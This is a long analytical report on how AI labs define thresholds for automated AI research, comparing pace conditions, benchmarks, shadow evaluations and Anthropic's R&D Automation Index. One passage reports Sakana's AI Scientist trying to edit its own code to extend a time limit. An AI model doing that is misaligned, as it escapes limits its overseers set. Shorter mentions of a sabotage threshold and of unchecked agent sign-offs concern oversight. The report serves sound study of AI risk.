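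Anthropic's pace condition asks for a doubling, which is much less than it may sound beside OpenAI's fivefold speedup. Progress compounds, so to double the pace is to square the yearly gain. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined gain of nine. If the normal yearly gain is *b* and progress runs *k* times as fast, the gain in a year is

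$$b^k$$

Doubling the pace gives 9² = 81, while five times the pace gives 9⁵, or about 59,000. The comparison is rough because OpenAI doesn't measure a generation in these units, but a company could be well past Anthropic's threshold and still far short of OpenAI's.

A fixed delay also has a larger proportional effect when progress is faster. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times. That wait would add about 9% to a five-month generation and nearly half to a 30-day one.

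### From one junior researcher to the whole staff

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force from 24 February 2026, replaced the clause about an entry-level researcher. An AI meets the new threshold if it can replace large teams of first-rate researchers, or dramatically speed them up, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic listed energy, robotics, weapons development and AI, but said it would test only for AI research, which is easier to assess and could speed up all the others. Its working test was whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

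Doubling the pace of progress had already been the higher of Anthropic's two AI R&D levels since March 2025. In effect, the company removed the lower level and kept the higher one, so being able to replace every new hire, but not the senior staff, is no longer enough for a model to cross an AI R&D threshold. Anthropic conceded that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

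Version 3.0 also gave sabotage its own threshold, which covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. These criteria fit the danger of sabotage much better than the earlier test of whether a model can do a junior researcher's entire job.

In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic explained why it had changed its approach to thresholds in general, but did not discuss the junior researcher. It had found pre-set capability levels far more ambiguous than it expected. Models had clearly approached some levels, but Anthropic could not tell from the tests whether they had crossed them. In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory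 studies took so long that better models were out before the results came in. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but an uncertain result was not persuasive.

The other reason was that one company might not be able to implement some safeguards by itself. Anthropic cited a RAND assessment that security against the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably need government help. It therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations alone.

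These reasons support changing what Anthropic promises more than they support the threshold it chose. Determining whether AI has doubled the pace of progress is at least as hard as determining whether it can replace a junior researcher, and Anthropic had to reword the test twice in less than five months.

### What "double" means

Readers of version 3.0 noticed that doubling the rate of progress could refer either to AI capabilities overall or to the productivity of researchers. On 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities. It described this as a minor update, but at the time the threshold could have been met under one reading and not the other. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, but even half the reported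 figure would have been a doubling of productivity. Progress may not double when productivity does, because researchers who write code four times as fast may still have to wait for the same computers.

The April version also turned the threshold into a choice of two conditions. Anthropic would consider itself past the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or if it saw or expected a doubled pace of progress that was plausibly due in large part to automated research. In July it raised the bar for the doubling. Let *v* be the current pace, *c* the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and *h* the fastest pace it had recorded over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. In April the requirement was

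$$v \geq 2c$$

and since 8 July it has been

$$v \geq 2\max(c, h)$$

Suppose capabilities used to grow by ten points a year on some index. The easy improvements then run out, so human researchers alone would now manage five, but AI assistance keeps growth at ten. Growth is double what it would be without AI, which would have met the April condition, but it is no faster than in the past, so it does not meet the July one.

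Anthropic said that it wanted to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that a steady pace is some reason to expect progress to stay steady. It admitted that the threshold had proven difficult to put into practice. The new condition leaves out a company in which AI already supplies half of all progress. If a large new data centre, for example, removed whatever was slowing the human researchers, the pace could jump before anyone had applied the safeguards.

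The companies' pace conditions now differ in almost every part:

| Pace condition | How fast | Compared with | What AI must have contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical, April 2025 | Five times, for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 | The model causes the improvement |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Twice | Progress from 2018 to 2024 | A model could bring it about |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Twice | The pace expected without AI | Plausibly a substantial part of the doubling |
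| Google, acceleration level, April 2026 | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates | Google's use of the model led to it |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice | The pace expected without AI and the fastest earlier pace | Plausibly a substantial part of the doubling |

The last column could decide a close case, because AI companies can rarely prove what caused a speedup. Anthropic's wording requires only a plausible link to automated research, so uncertainty counts towards a crossing. OpenAI's wording makes it easier to say that nobody has shown that the model caused the speedup.

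Anthropic's condition can also be met by a pace of progress that the company only expects. The company could therefore declare the threshold met on 10 November, even though its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it according to the model's safety document, dated the day before. Zinner notes that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The combination is still confusing, since a threshold in a safety policy usually identifies which model needs the safeguards.

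METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but that it was plausible they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. UA.News reported that Anthropic acknowledged to investors that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration straight away and might fail to do so again. A condition that includes expected progress can make up for some of this delay, provided the company's forecasts are better than its measurements.

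### Speed without independence, and the reverse

A model can meet a pace condition while people still make every important decision. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a five-month generation, researchers spend one month choosing what to try and judging results, and four months on code, experiments and routine analysis. If AI reduces those four months to almost nothing, each generation takes one month. This is the fivefold speedup that OpenAI requires, and the model would be Critical if it lasted for several months. But people would still have chosen every research question, and progress would stop without them.

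In the opposite case, a company short of computing power has a model that is better than any human scientist. Suppose three of the five months in a generation go to a large training run on a fixed number of chips, and the model cuts the other two months of research to a week. A generation then takes about three and a quarter months, so progress is only about one and a half times as fast as before. The model meets OpenAI's description of a superhuman research scientist, and it could meet Anthropic's condition about replacing the research staff, but it meets neither company's pace condition.

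This second situation might not last. A superhuman researcher would presumably try to train the same model with less computing, and if it succeeded, the three months would shrink too. So a company that relied on pace alone would be warned only after the model had removed the main obstacle to much faster progress. If it relied on autonomy alone, it would never be warned about the AI that helps its researchers work five times as fast. OpenAI and Anthropic are right to accept either condition, even though this gives them two vague descriptions to test instead of one.

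### Attempts at complete projects

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released the first version of its AI Scientist in August 2024. People supplied a template, a small working experiment in one of a few areas of machine learning. The system proposed changes to the experiment, ran them and wrote a paper about the results, for around $15 per paper. The template settled much of what a researcher would normally decide, including the general subject and the starting code. In some runs, the system hit a time limit and tried to edit its own code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment run faster.

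The second version, in 2025, did not use the templates. Sakana gave it the theme of a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Staff picked the three resulting papers they thought were best and submitted them unedited, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers scored one highly enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

One in three is not a high success rate for a workshop of this kind. Such workshops often accept well over half of submissions, while the main conference accepts around a quarter or a third. Sakana judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The selection also makes it hard to know how often the system succeeds. If one run in twenty produced a decent paper and staff chose the best three from sixty runs, the reviewers would see three decent papers and might think the system was reliable. Staff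 would also have done a good part of the research themselves by reading the other 57 papers and rejecting them.

AI agents were much stronger by 2026. CORE-Bench, for example, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had little room left to improve on the benchmark, according to Anthropic. Reproducing results is only a prerequisite for autonomous research, because the question, the method and the right answer all exist before the model starts.

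Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on weak supervision was more ambitious, and Anthropic called it the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project end to end. Anthropic's staff chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, so the agents could tell which of their ideas had worked and drop the rest without asking anyone. Sakana's system had a fairly free choice of question, but staff had to find the good papers among its output. An automated researcher in OpenAI's sense would have to both find a question worth asking and recognise a good answer to it, and neither system did both. When people in 2026 gave agents the questions behind two unpublished conference papers, the agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

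For a definition that requires a successor, the weakest part of Anthropic's demonstration is that the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys. Researchers test most ideas on small models first because large training runs are expensive, and some ideas that help a small model do little for a large one. An AI that designs its own successor has to predict which ideas will still work at scale, with few chances to check. The agents in April could try many ideas because their experiments were cheap, but a lab can't do that when every attempt is a frontier training run.

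## Whether automating engineering is enough

By 2026, AI agents did a large share of the machine learning engineering at frontier companies, building and running the code, data and training jobs for experiments whose aims people had set. People still chose most of the questions and judged the results. Researchers disagree about whether it would count as automated AI research if agents did all of the engineering but none of the choosing and judging. Some expect engineering alone to speed up progress enormously, while others think progress would soon be limited by how fast people can make good decisions. The dispute affects where a threshold falls, because a model could pass an engineering test long before it could choose a good question.

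### What researchers expected in 2024

For Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers and engineers what their daily work involved and which parts of it AI could take over in the next five years. Half had helped develop large language models at frontier companies or leading open-source models. All eight expected automation to centre on engineering tasks, such as coding and debugging, rather than on the judgement involved in creating hypotheses or analysing results.

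One reason was that some work is easier to check. A person can usually tell whether a bug is gone, so even an unreliable debugging tool saves time. A research conclusion is much harder to verify. One interviewee imagined an agent that tests a new model design and reports that it failed, leaving the researcher unsure whether the design is bad or the agent made a mistake. Interviewees also thought AI was weak at open-ended planning and at ideas far from its training data, and choosing research directions requires both.

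Six of the eight said that planning was extremely important, since a poorly chosen topic can spoil a whole project, but they described it as fairly quick. Engineering and debugging took up far more of the day. An AI that did only the engineering could therefore save researchers many hours while leaving the most consequential decisions to them.

Owen then described two tests in development at the time. In one, an agent had to replace a component of a language model with a more efficient variant, retrain the model and measure the result. In the other, it had to find a timing bug in code for graphics chips. Five interviewees thought that an agent able to run well-defined experiments like the first would greatly accelerate AI R&D, and one said it would automate 60% of the job. A more sceptical interviewee expected it to save only hours or days in a project of several months, arguing that researchers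 who try something new learn from writing the code themselves, because they see every decision and can go back to it when a result looks wrong.

Two interviewees predicted that agents would implement experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years, and agents did so in about two. The two pessimists wrongly expected AI to help mainly with easier software work. But they also doubted that agents able to pass the two tests would speed up research much, and the improvement in agents doesn't refute that. Owen interviewed eight people, some of them professional acquaintances, so the interviews can't show what the whole field believed. Still, the interviewees' disagreement about the value of engineering remains the main disagreement.

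### What the benchmarks leave out

Most tests of AI research ability measure how well an agent can improve a fixed score, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The early ones were close to pure engineering. MLE-bench consists of 75 contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. METR's RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on seven research engineering problems under a time limit. OpenAI's PaperBench is more ambitious, since agents have to replicate published machine learning papers from scratch, but the ideas they implement are already known to work.

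The 2026 tests leave more decisions to the agent. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* gives an agent a small language model that has not yet learned to follow instructions, a single H100 chip and ten hours to raise the model's scores by further training. The agent chooses the data and methods itself, and the rules forbid starter code and human interaction. In March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the instruction-following versions released by the models' own developers, who weren't limited to ten hours on one chip. Stronger agents have come out since, so the gap is probably smaller now. The ban on human interaction seems to have had exceptions. Kirgis and colleagues found a note on the leaderboard that someone had prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

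AIRS-Bench covers even more of the research cycle. As *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes it, agents receive 20 tasks from recent papers, with no baseline code, and have 24 hours on one H200 chip to come up with ideas, test them and refine them. The score places each result between the worst agent's and the best published one. It uses a logarithmic scale,

$$\varphi(s) = -\log_{10}\left|s - s^{\text{opt}}\right|$$

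where *s* is the agent's result and *s*<sup>opt</sup> the best possible one. On this scale, going from 90% to 99% accuracy counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%, because each step removes nine tenths of the remaining errors.

These tests involve some judgement, because an agent with only ten or 24 hours has to decide which ideas to try and when to abandon one. But someone else has already decided that the problem is worth solving and that a higher score means a better solution. An agent that can measure its progress after every attempt needs much less judgement than one that must first work out what would count as an answer.

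Longer tasks don't necessarily involve more judgement. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares seven frontier models on 36 long tasks, with three runs of each model on each task (756 runs in total). The tasks cover model development, system optimisation, puzzles and code for Nvidia chips, so an agent could work on one for a long time without having to question its aim. Length does affect performance, however. According to *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents match or beat human baselines on short, well-scoped tasks but fall short of experts over longer periods.

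### What the companies' figures cover

Anthropic draws the line between engineering and research in much the same place as Owen's interviewees. Claude's share of merged code, which was above 80% in May 2026, measures engineering. It counts lines that entered the production codebase and that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is also conservative because software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. If a threshold required AI to write 85% of the code, Anthropic might or might not have met it in May, depending on which code it counted.

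Anthropic also gives each new model the same speed test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Owen's interviewees had mixed opinions in 2024 on whether AI could do this kind of optimisation, but on this test at least, AI now does far better than people.

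The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. A company has usually already optimized the code for its largest runs, which leaves less room for improvement. Comparing models is more informative because they all start from the same code, but the test doesn't require them to choose a goal.

Anthropic thinks Claude still has large gaps in choosing goals, in engineering as well as research. To test a smaller kind of judgement, the company found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour during an investigation, such as one into why a training run kept crashing. It gave various Claude models the work up to the detour and had them suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the outcome of the investigation, compared each suggestion with the researcher's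 choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%.

That may sound as if the model has better judgement than the researchers, but Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher went wrong. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models improved on it only about 20% of the time. If a researcher takes a detour at one decision in ten, a model that took over all ten decisions would improve on the human choice about

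$$0.1 \times 64\% + 0.9 \times 20\% \approx 24\%$$

of the time. Some of the other suggestions may have been just as good as the human's, so the model isn't necessarily worse in the remaining 76%. The improvement between models still suggests that judgement about next steps is getting better, but this is a long way from choosing a research programme.

OpenAI examined what its researchers ask agents to do. It used a list of research tasks from Epoch AI to sort the agents' output into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating. In January 2026, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the output.

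This matches what people expected in 2024, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI measured tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, and stating a decision takes far fewer tokens than writing a program. If an agent wrote a one-page research plan and then 10,000 lines of code to implement it, planning would be a tiny fraction of its output even though the agent had done all the planning. The token count is therefore less informative than OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

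Agents have also taken over some work that only experienced colleagues used to do. OpenAI's staff report that agents are excellent at fixing problems with internal research infrastructure. One of Owen's interviewees had thought this would be difficult because nobody publishes much about it. Fewer researchers now ask for help in the company's main support channel. Fortune (2026) reported that several teams had stopped holding office hours for such problems, but OpenAI mentions only one that stopped entirely.

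### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do research when nobody had fixed a score in advance. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. The agents received no hints about promising approaches. For each paper, one of its authors then graded the agents' work as a conference reviewer would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. They chose it over sending AI-written papers to blind review, as Sakana had, partly because reviewers are inconsistent.

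The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model's own use, a separate computing budget, full web access, and several AI tools for reviewing its drafts.

One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights. The agent chose five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It trained models on text that showed each trait and measured the effect mainly by counting words typical of that trait. The reviewer saw no good reason for choosing these five. He also thought the measurement might be circular, because a model trained on text full of formal words will use more of them whether or not its personality has changed more broadly. He gave the paper 2 out of 6, a clear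 rejection.

The other question concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. These models can lose accuracy without warning when new data differs from the examples they were given, and the agent had to design an alarm for this. It tried several signals from inside the model, and none worked well. It then concluded that no internal signal could do better than methods that ignore the model's internals. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy and gave the paper 1 out of 6. He added that the signals the agent tried don't work in his own experience either, so the agent was apparently right about those signals but generalized much too far from them.

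Both agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed crashing machines and produced complete papers. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in OpenClaw, which the research team patched. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected at least one agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. Like the sceptics in 2024, they were too pessimistic about engineering.

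Both reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Judging from the logs, the agents went wrong after an idea failed. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected all six approaches it considered within fourteen hours, based on small tests, and then spent days refining its negative result. Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

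In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious, but listed them alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. They had decent ideas but were bad at recognising that an approach had failed and finding a better one, so the division that people drew in 2024 between ideas and engineering isn't quite right.

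Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written what they read, and they were also coauthors of the study, whose core team includes people known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The task may have encouraged the agents to persist, since they had to submit a paper and could not report that they had no result. Acceptance at NeurIPS is also a high standard. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and most junior researchers would probably fail in six days.

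More time would probably not have helped, though, because the agents didn't use the resources they had. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes over time, while this one found data with real changes. But its experiments were still too small, and it made no new contribution. It spent its whole budget in just over two days. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on one model or scaffold, but the models tested date from mid-2026, and stronger ones have since been released.

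### How much engineering can speed up the whole

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what automated engineering is worth. If engineering makes up 60% of the labour in a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole runs

$$\frac{1}{0.4 + 0.6/10} \approx 2.2$$

times faster. If the engineering took no time at all, the figure would be 2.5. If engineering makes up 90% of the labour, the project runs about 5.3 times faster with a tenfold speedup, and at most ten times faster.

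The estimate depends heavily on the share, which nobody has measured well. The 60% figure matches a guess by one of Owen's interviewees about well-defined experiments. Anthropic argues that acceleration would continue even if Claude never developed good taste. It supposes that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, which would allow a speedup of more than tenfold. But that percentage leaves out the time people spend interpreting results, which Anthropic itself counts as research rather than engineering.

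Further improvements in engineering soon have little effect. In the 60% case, a tenfold speedup reduces engineering to 6 units and leaves 40 units of judgement, so judgement takes up 87% of the remaining time. Doubling the speed of engineering again would raise the overall speedup only from 2.2 to 2.3, while doubling the speed of judgement instead would raise it to 3.8. Researchers can't avoid this limit by running several projects at once, because each project still needs the same 40 units from a person.

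The formula covers labour but not the time that researchers spend waiting for computers. If 40% of a project's calendar time goes to training runs that AI can't shorten, the speedups are much smaller:

| Engineering's share of labour | Engineering ten times faster | Engineering instant | Ten times faster, with 40% of calendar time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 1.9 |

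The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, but faster engineering can create more work that requires judgement. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew, and staff came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. The sceptic in Owen's interviews would add that researchers understand their results less well when they haven't written the code. If these effects raised the judgement required in a project from 40 units to 50, even instant engineering would make the project only twice as fast.

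But reorganising the work can also raise the limit that the formula gives. A researcher who used to spend a week deciding which of ten experiments to run can now run all ten and look at the results, so the project needs less judgement than before.

### Whether many trials can replace good judgement

The best argument that automating engineering is enough starts from how AI research usually makes progress. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If most progress comes from this kind of work, an AI with mediocre judgment about what to try could make up for it by trying more things.

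Suppose one in ten of an expert's ideas works, but only one in a hundred of an AI's. If the expert needs a 40-hour week to test an idea, a success takes ten weeks on average. An AI that tests one idea an hour would have a success about every four days, despite being ten times worse at choosing ideas. This advantage could grow quickly if the company ran many copies of the AI.

The AI also has to recognise its successes. Suppose a test passes every good idea and 5% of bad ones. To find ten good ideas, the expert tests 100 and gets four or five false successes. The AI has to test 1,000 and gets about 50, so most of its apparent discoveries are wrong. If the errors are random, it can retest the 60 apparent successes, which would leave only two or three false ones. But if the test is flawed, for example because it rewards something that only helps small models, repeating it will give the same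 wrong answer.

Anthropic's experiment on weak supervision fits this pattern. The agents had a clear score and could run many trials, but repeating their small experiments would not have revealed that the method transferred poorly to larger models. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no score, and they stopped exploring even though more trials would have required almost no additional resources.

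*FML-bench* (2026) compares six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks and finds that a complex search strategy doesn't guarantee good results. A better strategy might still compensate for weak judgement, but this finding gives little support to the idea that a more elaborate scaffold can do so.

Computing power is the other obstacle. If an experiment costs $200 in labour and $1,800 in computing, free engineering makes it 10% cheaper, so the same budget pays for about 11% more trials. That is far too few for an AI that needs ten times as many trials as an expert. Whitfill and Wu (2025) argue that computing and intellectual labour are complements in frontier experiments, so adding one helps less without more of the other. Erdil and Barnett (2025) also argue that automating AI R&D alone would probably not accelerate AI progress. OpenAI expects computing to matter more as other bottlenecks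 shrink. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but the company's available computing had also grown a lot, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone.

Trials can therefore best replace judgement when experiments need little computing power and the score is reliable. Much AI research meets these conditions, including much of the work that makes training code more efficient. Efficiency gains also free up computing power for other experiments, which weakens the objection somewhat. Kirgis and colleagues concede that rapid progress may not depend on the open-ended skills they tested. The case that automating engineering is enough is weakest for methods whose value becomes clear only in a very large training run.

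Judgement may also stop being a human advantage. Anthropic thinks research taste may be one more ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires. The next-step results are consistent with this, though they cover small decisions. If AI does acquire research taste, the dispute over engineering will matter mostly for the period before then, when a company needs to know whether it has already reached a threshold.

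### What each view implies for the wording

Someone who thinks automating engineering is enough should define the threshold in terms of engineering and expect models to meet it fairly soon. The AI Futures Project's automated coder is a milestone of this kind. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure, because it could reach 100% while people still specified every experiment in detail. A better threshold would be based on the human labour needed to turn a written idea into a correctly run experiment. For example, it could be met when this takes a tenth of the human time it took in 2024, across a representative set of the company's experiments. The set should include large training runs, or the company could meet the threshold with cheap experiments that contribute little to its next model.

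Someone who thinks judgement is the limit should set a threshold that tests the AI's own choices and judgements. Fixed-score benchmarks can't do this. Shadow evaluations come closer, and a threshold could require an AI to answer a stated fraction of unpublished research questions well enough to satisfy experts. The threshold would also have to specify which kind of judgement is required. The agents in 2026 could propose sensible hypotheses but couldn't tell when to abandon them, so they might qualify as autonomous researchers under a threshold that required only "generating research ideas".

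A threshold based only on judgement would miss the case described earlier, in which progress is five times faster but people still make every important decision. A tenfold speedup in engineering could produce this if engineering is 90% of the labour and computing isn't a constraint. If engineering is 60% of the labour, the same speedup would make research slightly more than twice as fast, which could be enough to meet Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. If 40% of the time is spent waiting for computers, research wouldn't double in speed in either case.

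Both an engineering condition and a judgement condition can therefore be useful, but a policy should keep them separate. The engineering condition should specify that people supply the question and the score, and the judgement condition should specify that they supply neither. If a policy had a single condition on "AI research", a company could cite excellent benchmark results to argue that its model is a capable researcher, then cite the model's poor choice of questions to argue that it is still below the threshold.

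## Rating autonomy task by task

A policy that separates engineering from judgement still has to give one verdict on each, even though each covers many kinds of work. Within engineering, for example, an agent may be excellent at repairing crashed machines and poor at choosing training data. A finer method is to list the tasks that make up AI research, rate how fully AI does each one, and base the threshold on all the ratings. Epoch AI published such a list in June 2026, and three months later Anthropic used the list's rating scale to measure its own research.

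### A task list for AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) begins by criticizing how people forecast when AI will automate AI research. They extend trends that are easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of tasks a model can finish. But fine-tuning a small model is very different from coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. With a list of tasks, a forecaster could see which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers.

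Economists already study automation task by task. Their standard source is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations and the tasks and skills each one involves. The occupation closest to a frontier AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which describes almost everything an AI engineer does. If AI took over debugging but not the choice of experiments, a rating of that task could not show the difference. O\*NET has to cover the whole economy, so it could hardly describe one small, new profession in much more detail.

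Epoch AI's list covers only that profession and has more than sixty tasks. They fall into six categories that follow the research cycle, each with inputs and outputs. "Run", for example, might take in a benchmark with its supporting software and produce a set of results. Its subcategories are monitoring runs, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping the service that answers users' requests reliable. The individual tasks are grouped under these subcategories. OpenAI has since used the same list to sort its agents' output.

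Epoch AI split a task when AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It made especially fine divisions in work that needs research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do it. It considered arranging the list by stage of model development, but a task like writing code for experiments would then have appeared several times.

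The list came from a literature review and brainstorming, and Epoch AI calls it a first attempt. A company would presumably find gaps in it within a day but could also fill them.

### The scale from 0 to 5

Epoch AI rated each task by how much it thinks current AI systems automate it. The table illustrates each level with the same piece of work, looking after a large training run that may fail at any time.

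| Level | What AI does | Looking after a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | An engineer watches the graphs and makes every repair |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The engineer asks a chatbot what an unfamiliar error message means |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | AI summarises the overnight logs, and the engineer finds the fault and fixes it |
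| 3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | The engineer says where to look, AI writes the repair, and the engineer decides whether to restart |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Told to keep the run healthy, AI finds and repairs a fault, and the engineer checks the diagnosis and approves the restart |
| 5, autonomous | The task from end to end, with little or no human involvement | AI repairs and restarts the run at night, and the engineer may never hear about it |

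Epoch AI admits that the ratings are quite subjective and suggests that internal benchmarks could improve on them. The scale, like most of the companies' definitions, leaves out reliability and cost, so an agent that saved 19 of 20 runs and ruined the other might still get a 5.

### From supervised to autonomous

A threshold for research without people would probably sit between levels 4 and 5, where the scale is least precise. At level 4 a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs", which covers different kinds of help. One engineer might overrule a third of the agent's diagnoses, while another might have approved 500 in a row unchanged. Both agents get a 4, though the first would wreck training runs if left alone and the second would probably be fine.

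The second agent reaches level 5 when its engineer stops checking on it, even though the model is unchanged. A change in company policy alone can therefore move a task up to level 5. Policy can also hold a task at level 4, since a company that requires a signature on every restart keeps it there however good its models become.

That isn't necessarily a flaw, because a task is less dangerous when a person really checks the work. But people can sign off on work without checking it. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, so most of them can't have had a person's full attention.

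The phrase "little or no human involvement" also leaves the upper level open to interpretation. Anthropic's version of level 5 seems stricter than Epoch AI's. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it as an AI identifying a problem, determining what work it requires, developing and testing a solution, and deploying it, all without human involvement. Under Epoch AI's wording, a task could count as autonomous even if a person assigned it and occasionally stepped in. A finding of "nothing at level 5" is therefore weaker evidence of the models' limits when the rater uses the stricter version.

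The step may also have a large effect on speed. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* covers an Anthropic study of how its staff use AI, according to which agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If only 20% of a session is work, an agent that never had to wait could finish up to

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.8} = 5$$

times sooner. Research as a whole would speed up by less. Employees run several agents at once, so one agent often waits while its user attends to another, and some of the waits end with a decision that improves the result. Even so, moving a task from level 4 to level 5 might save more time than moving it from 3 to 4, when the agent takes on more of the work but still stops for approval.

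### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Epoch AI rated tasks in general. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic applied the scale to work its own staff were doing. The resulting R&D Automation Index measures how AI is used rather than what it is capable of.

Anthropic began by sampling 20% of the relevant staff. It used their work records for July 2026, including Slack messages and other documents, to reconstruct about 15,000 tasks, which it grouped into 542 categories. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the categories form a hierarchy, with 378 at the most specific level. Even 378 is about six times the number on Epoch AI's list.

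Anthropic then froze the categories so that the index couldn't rise just because staff had moved to work that is easier to automate. For each category, a Claude agent looked for evidence of how people did the work and how much of it they left to AI. A separate Claude model then assigned the category a level from 0 to 5.

In August 2026, 26% of the work was at level 4 or above, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and nothing was at level 5. Most of the work, between 64% and 74%, was therefore at level 3, where a person directs the AI closely and puts the pieces together.

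The index behind the 26% doesn't measure speed, although Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help to speed up the development of future models. A category at level 4 might take a tenth of the time it used to, or nearly as long as before if checking is slow. A person also still supervised every category counted in the 26%, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude did a quarter of the research without people.

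The rise from 1% to 26% in six months may also overstate how suddenly agents improved. If agents in February could do almost enough of many tasks to count as leading them, a modest improvement would have moved all those tasks up to that level at about the same time. Around two thirds of the work is now one level below, so the share could jump again for the same reason.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some outside support to an index that puts most work at level 3 and none at level 5. According to The Indian Express, METR found that people remained in control of research and that the acceleration came largely from using AI as an assistant. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

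Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, which would make the frozen basket more useful. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still relied on the September post. In an early November statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised another report within weeks on the speed of progress.

### What the agreement figures validate

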